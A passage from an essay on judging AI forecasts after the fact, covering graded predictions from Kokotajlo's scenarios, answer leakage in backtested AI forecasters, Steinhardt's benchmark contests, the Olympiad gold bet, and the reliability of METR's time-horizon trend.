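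In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outsider graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, judging 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The post gives the last two totals as 8 and 6 because of an adding error. The share that was fully right fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario.

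The grader also scored each prediction's difficulty, from 1 for already generally known to 5 for prescient. Hindsight bias could distort these scores the most, because the grader had to judge in 2025 how hard each prediction was in 2021. All seven wrong predictions got at least 3. Hard predictions may fail more often, but hindsight could also have raised these scores, since Fischhoff's students tended to rate endings as less likely when they thought those endings hadn't happened. Hindsight may likewise have made the correct predictions look easier than they were, in which case Kokotajlo deserves more credit than he got.

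Some of the verdicts are questionable. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring no models substantially bigger than the year before, and the grader listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive hits. Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and treated the same prediction as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. Kokotajlo didn't dispute this.

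Another of the "most impressive" predictions was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As evidence, the grader first cited a model that had used about a fourteenth of that. A commenter suggested one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ instead, and the grader switched to it. The second figure is much closer, but the grader should have looked for the largest run of 2024 rather than a run close to the prediction.

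In the interview, Kokotajlo says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years in which chatbots began to reason in writing and then to act as agents. He admits that he overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He also says he "basically missed" on AI propaganda, which he had expected to split the internet into separate ideological camps. He adds that propaganda may have had exactly the effect he predicted without anyone noticing. That may be so, but graders can't check a prediction against an effect no one has noticed.

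In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's essay held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. A single overall score hides this difference, which matters when deciding how far to trust Kokotajlo on questions such as how governments will react to AI.

The blogger Scott Alexander remarked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who overlooked the essay's date could take it for a slightly muddled history of the following four years. But readers who know the history can correct the muddled parts without noticing. As a better test, Kokotajlo suggests asking yourself how crazy the story would have seemed in 2021. Fischhoff's second experiment showed, however, that people who know an outcome are bad at imagining that they don't. Comments readers wrote in 2021 would be better evidence.

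For their next scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tried to make claims that others could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, then graded the first year themselves. They estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. These are some of the individual results:

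| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that these seven would not dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a February figure of 75%, or 84% using the median. They chose the less flattering method, so self-interest is not an obvious explanation, but if they had published an averaging rule with the scenario, they would not have had to choose one later.

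Lifland and Kokotajlo also had to decide which version of a forecast to grade. The evaluation group METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that this length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast trajectory from their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their published graph, which contained an error. They report both numbers, but 0.66 is the grade for the published forecast because readers in 2025 saw the faulty curve.

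The most disputed score concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and the forecasters lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. They thought that by the end of the year it had only reached the level they had originally assumed for the start. The AI Futures Project (2026), Kokotajlo's organisation, told a reader that the resulting grade was "arguably" too harsh. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts adds that the 17% score refers to the pace of progress, not to the share of the predicted speed-up that AI delivers. But the forecast also included a starting level, which was too high. The fairest solution is to grade the level and the growth separately.

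Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's non-numerical predictions to be on pace. They acknowledged that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true at publication. One reader complained that they hadn't said which company was in the lead, and that nobody could grade the claim that companies update models "frequently" without knowing how often that meant.

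An earlier outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), called the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" because those for August had come true by the end of September, only a month late. But the scenario had appeared in April, so about five months of predicted progress had taken six. That is roughly 83% of the predicted pace, which makes "substantially vindicated" seem too generous.

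In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note that 2027 had been its *most likely* year for human-level AI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Anyone grading the title in 2028 will have to decide whether a forecast of a most likely year can be wrong.

### AI models that already know the answer

Researchers often backtest AI forecasters on questions that have already resolved, because waiting for new ones to resolve takes months. A backtest is fair only if the model has no access to the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the answers can leak. A model trained after the 2024 American election may have had the result in its training data, and a model that searches for news may find pages containing information from after the supposed forecast date.

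Alur and colleagues, who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, estimate that the second kind of leak occurs in about 1.65% of search results. A forecaster may read many results for each question. If it read 40 and the leaks were spread at random, about half of all questions would have at least one leak. In practice, leaks probably cluster on certain questions, and some won't reveal the answer.

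To check their backtests, Alur and colleagues built a system to detect leaks and tested their forecaster on live prediction markets, where nobody knew the answers yet. In the backtests, the forecaster had matched superforecasters on one set of questions and done slightly worse than market prices on a harder set. The live results supported those findings. They call the live sample modest, but it is the more convincing check because a leak detector can miss leaks.

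Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't seem to work. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu tested whether GPT-4o had memorised economic data from before its training cutoff in October 2023. According to CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research*, the model recalled stock-index levels and other figures accurately even when they told it to disregard later dates or masked parts of the material.

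GPT-4o only partly resembles Fischhoff's students. The students judged how likely an event would have seemed, whereas GPT-4o was retrieving stored facts, more like someone who has seen the exam answers. Researchers could make a closer comparison by asking a model how likely an event had seemed beforehand, with and without telling it the outcome. They can also run an old model whose training stopped before the event, whereas a person can't unlearn an outcome.

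### A procedure for grading old forecasts

The following steps would have prevented many of the problems in these cases.

1. Grade the original text from a dated copy, mistakes included. If the forecaster has since corrected something, as with the METR curve, give the corrected result separately.
2. Write down what would make each prediction true or false before looking up the details. Define words like "common" and "substantially bigger", and decide whether something that comes early or late counts. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), the grader also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.
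3. Count every prediction, including the dull ones and the failures. The editors of the State of AI Report (2026) do this for their yearly forecasts, and list 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. Settle how to split up long sentences before grading, and set aside anything that was already true at publication.
4. Find at least two raters who have no stake in the result, have them work separately, and publish their disagreements.
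5. Compare the score with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing changes or that existing trends continue. Forecasts that other people made at the time are better still, but someone has to have recorded them, because it is too late to ask for them afterwards. Kurzweil's 42% would be impressive if a person who merely extended the trends of 1999 had scored 10%, and unremarkable if that person had scored 40%.

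## Was AI progress predictable?

People who look back on the rise of AI often say it was bound to happen once companies had enough computing power. Others say nobody could have seen it coming. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) come close to saying both. They write that more computing power, more data and better algorithms drive "consistent capability gains across domains", and also that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". Both claims could be true if average capability rises steadily while particular abilities arrive at surprising times.

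The claim that an AI advance was bound to happen is an example of creeping determinism. People can also make the opposite mistake by saying that nobody could have seen it coming, which makes the advance look less foreseeable than it was.

Forecasts recorded before an advance in AI can show whether anyone predicted it and whether it was as obvious as it now looks. They can't show whether it was inevitable, because a result can follow from its causes even when no one knows enough to predict it. Eclipses, for example, were just as certain before astronomers could calculate them. Showing that computing power made the advance inevitable would require records of how much computing power each model used and what the model could do.

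### Steinhardt's forecasting contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four benchmarks, or standard tests. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. These were their central forecasts for the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
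|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from school to professional level) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90% likely. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was fast.

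Lack of effort doesn't explain the miss well. The prizes were small, averaging about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a team with a good track record, about $2,500 for a forecast without those limits. Under Samotsvety's forecast, 50.3% would have been a fairly high result even for 2026.

The MATH result is some evidence against the view that progress simply followed from computing power. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if trends continued. Anyone who extrapolated from model size alone in 2021 would therefore have expected slow progress.

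Forecasters had some reason to expect a jump, though. One reader later pointed out that scores on an older language test, LAMBADA, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The reader thought forecasters should have given a very high MATH score more than a 5% chance, but admitted to saying so with hindsight. A single example chosen after the event is weak evidence. A list of first-year score gains on every benchmark would be better, and someone could have compiled one in 2021.

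Forecasters did better the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) graded the predictions Steinhardt had published in July 2022 for June 2023. MATH reached 69.6%, slightly below his central forecast, and MMLU reached 86.4%, somewhat above his forecast for it. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again guessed too low on MMLU, with a central forecast of about 72.5% in July 2022. After one large surprise, some people could predict the next year's scores reasonably well, but two questions are too few to show much more.

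Because Steinhardt had also published his reasons, he could check whether his forecasts had been right for those reasons. He estimated that about 11 points of an 18-point gain on MATH came from a bigger model, more training data and a better balance between the two. He attributed another 8 to training the model on step-by-step solutions, and subtracted one because it had less mathematical training data. These are educated guesses, since OpenAI had published few details of how it trained GPT-4. On MMLU, scale seems to have mattered most. But the MATH record also required someone to adapt GPT-4 to mathematics within the year, and Steinhardt did not think that was obvious "even with the benefit of hindsight".

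### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the same rules as the students, with no tools or internet access.

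The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 settled questions from the institute's tournament. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%, and AI experts 8.6%.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had recorded their odds after an argument in November 2021. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built in time for the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The table scores both forecasts alongside those from the tournament, although the questions were worded slightly differently.

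| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament AI experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| A reader of the bet | 30% | 0.49 |

Everyone in the table thought gold was unlikely, so it's hard to call the result obvious in 2022. But it wasn't unthinkable either, since a play-money market on the bet stood at 58% until one trader, who thought that far too high, bet it down to 40%. Early prices in such a market aren't very reliable, and another reader later remarked that this one had behaved oddly. The reader who said 30% has the best score in the table but, when asked for the reasoning, offered only an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. One result isn't enough to show whether that was insight or luck.

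The medal was much less surprising by the time it happened. Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, and the market then stood at 69%. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* listed AlphaProof's result among the reasons to expect a strong performance. Anyone who now recalls that the medal was "clearly coming" may be accurately remembering the expectations of 2025 but wrongly attributing them to 2022.

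Christiano also wrote in advance how he would change his views if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and would take the loss as evidence that his ranges were too narrow. Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit because he had given the event twice the probability, so someone who had trusted the two equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought this change was far too large for a question neither man had studied for long and suggested a factor of 1.05 rather than 2, and Christiano largely agreed.

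The bet was less useful for settling the deeper disagreement. Christiano said beforehand that it had little to do with extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Several commenters had expected specialised programs to solve the geometry problems and inequalities, but Wei said OpenAI had not used a narrow method built for the task. When the market paid out, one reader could no longer remember which views of AI had produced the two forecasts.

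### METR's trend line

Trends are easier to predict than medals, or at least they look easier after someone has plotted them. The best-known trend in AI comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

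If the horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months, after *t* months it is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). This is a straight line on a graph where each step up the vertical axis is a doubling. The line looks inevitable partly because METR fitted it to models that already existed. Fitting a line means choosing the start and slope that bring it closest to the data, so a good fit to old models doesn't prove that the line will predict new ones. Only models released after March 2025 could test its predictions.

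tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's estimates that OpenAI's o3 could do tasks of 1 hour 32 minutes and that GPT-5, which came out about four months later, could do tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes. A doubling time of seven months fits these two figures almost exactly. But the same rate would have predicted only about four hours by February 2026, and METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about twelve hours. METR had changed its set of tasks in between, which may account for part of the difference.

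Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours, and her forecast depended heavily on how fast horizons would double. Over thirteen months, five hours grows to 18 if the horizon doubles every seven months and to 48 if it doubles every four.

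In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had decided by March, ten months before her forecast's target date, that the forecast was much too low. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours, if it could still be measured. To grow from 12 hours to 100 in ten months, the horizon would have to double about every 3.3 months.

The measurement alone doesn't justify so large a revision. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains Cotra's entire January range. She acknowledged this and relied more on the tasks themselves. The model could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours.

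Some forecasts have instead overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably compelling arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps he had thought possible. The coding-test forecast for mid-2025 in *AI 2027* was also too high.

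METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that takes judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. According to the article, METR's original plot also showed a doubling every four months, but the headline figure was actually seven. This may be a slip, but it makes the recent pace look as if it had been there from the start.

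The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems to be more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about 1.2 doublings. A forecaster with exactly the right growth rate could therefore still be wrong about when models would really reach a given horizon, by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months or about eight if it doubles every seven.

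A steady doubling of AI time horizons may not mean steady improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted to the easier range could make later progress look more certain than it was.

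A correct forecast of the benchmark can also be a poor forecast of work outside it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, so the gap doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. But someone who used the trend to predict when AI could do a month of real research would have been much too optimistic.

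### When is a surprise evidence of a bad forecast?

Events given an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so Christiano could have judged the evidence well and still lost. Even at the superforecasters' 2.3%, the event should happen in about one of every 43 such forecasts, and people hear more about that one than about the other 42. To show that a forecast was unreasonable, a critic has to point to evidence the forecaster should have used at the time.

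Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament at first expected the best MATH score in 2024 to be very low. Their combined forecast gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55%, although Google's Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks this was because they had missed the Minerva result, perhaps for lack of time. They could have corrected that mistake at the time by looking up the current record.

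Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than a single miss. AI did better than expected on all four of the tournament's settled questions about AI performance, which covered MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the questions were independent, all four forecasts would be too low one time in sixteen.

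The four questions were not independent, however, because a better language model helps with all of them. If their results were perfectly correlated, we would learn no more from four misses than from one. The later misses are stronger evidence, because people already knew about the earlier ones. One tournament participant cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress, yet the group still underestimated it.

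These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. This makes it more likely that the forecasters were too cautious about AI in particular, or at least about language models, and not about technology in general.

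The record for AI as a whole is more mixed. In Steinhardt's first contest, progress on the altered images was slower than forecast. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. Those questions came before the big gains in language models, and many were about other areas of AI. The evidence that forecasters underestimated progress is fairly good for language-model benchmarks from 2021 to 2025, but it doesn't justify applying the same correction to every AI forecast.

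Some of the timing was almost a matter of chance. The 50.3% on MATH came out on the last day that counted for the forecasts. Had Google published a day later, the official result would have been far lower and the forecasters would have looked much better, although AI would have been no less capable. Forecasters can reasonably hope to predict that scores will rise over a few years, but they have much less hope of predicting the day a company will publish.

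### What the public record can't settle

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones but found the data inadequate. He then audited the evidence available on 12 August 2026. Of the 62 AI systems he selected, only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon.

The gaps depend on whether a system's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. Companies had published enough to estimate computing power for all 35 systems with downloadable weights, but none of those had a METR horizon. Among the 27 closed systems, 19 had no estimate of computing power, including every one from 2026. A line through the remaining seven would look smooth, but it could not show whether the gains came from computing power, better algorithms or more effort at the time of use. The claim that progress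 was bound to follow from computing power is therefore very hard to test with public data, though the companies may have private records that would make a test possible.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 measurements he examined, or 73%, came from METR's programme. These 52 measurements share tasks and methods, so one error could affect them all. He chose the 62 systems himself and says the list is not complete, so the percentages describe only his sample.

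Changes to the tests also make progress harder to measure. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions of its task set, and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Recent progress can therefore look faster partly because the tasks changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported the same overall doubling time since 2019 as before, 196 days, but METR had kept the old estimates for the earliest models. It had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

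Costa asks forecasters to state which version of a test they mean, which tools and how much computing power the model may use, and how they will compare results if the test changes. Without those details, someone can later choose a version of the test that makes the outcome look either inevitable or completely surprising.
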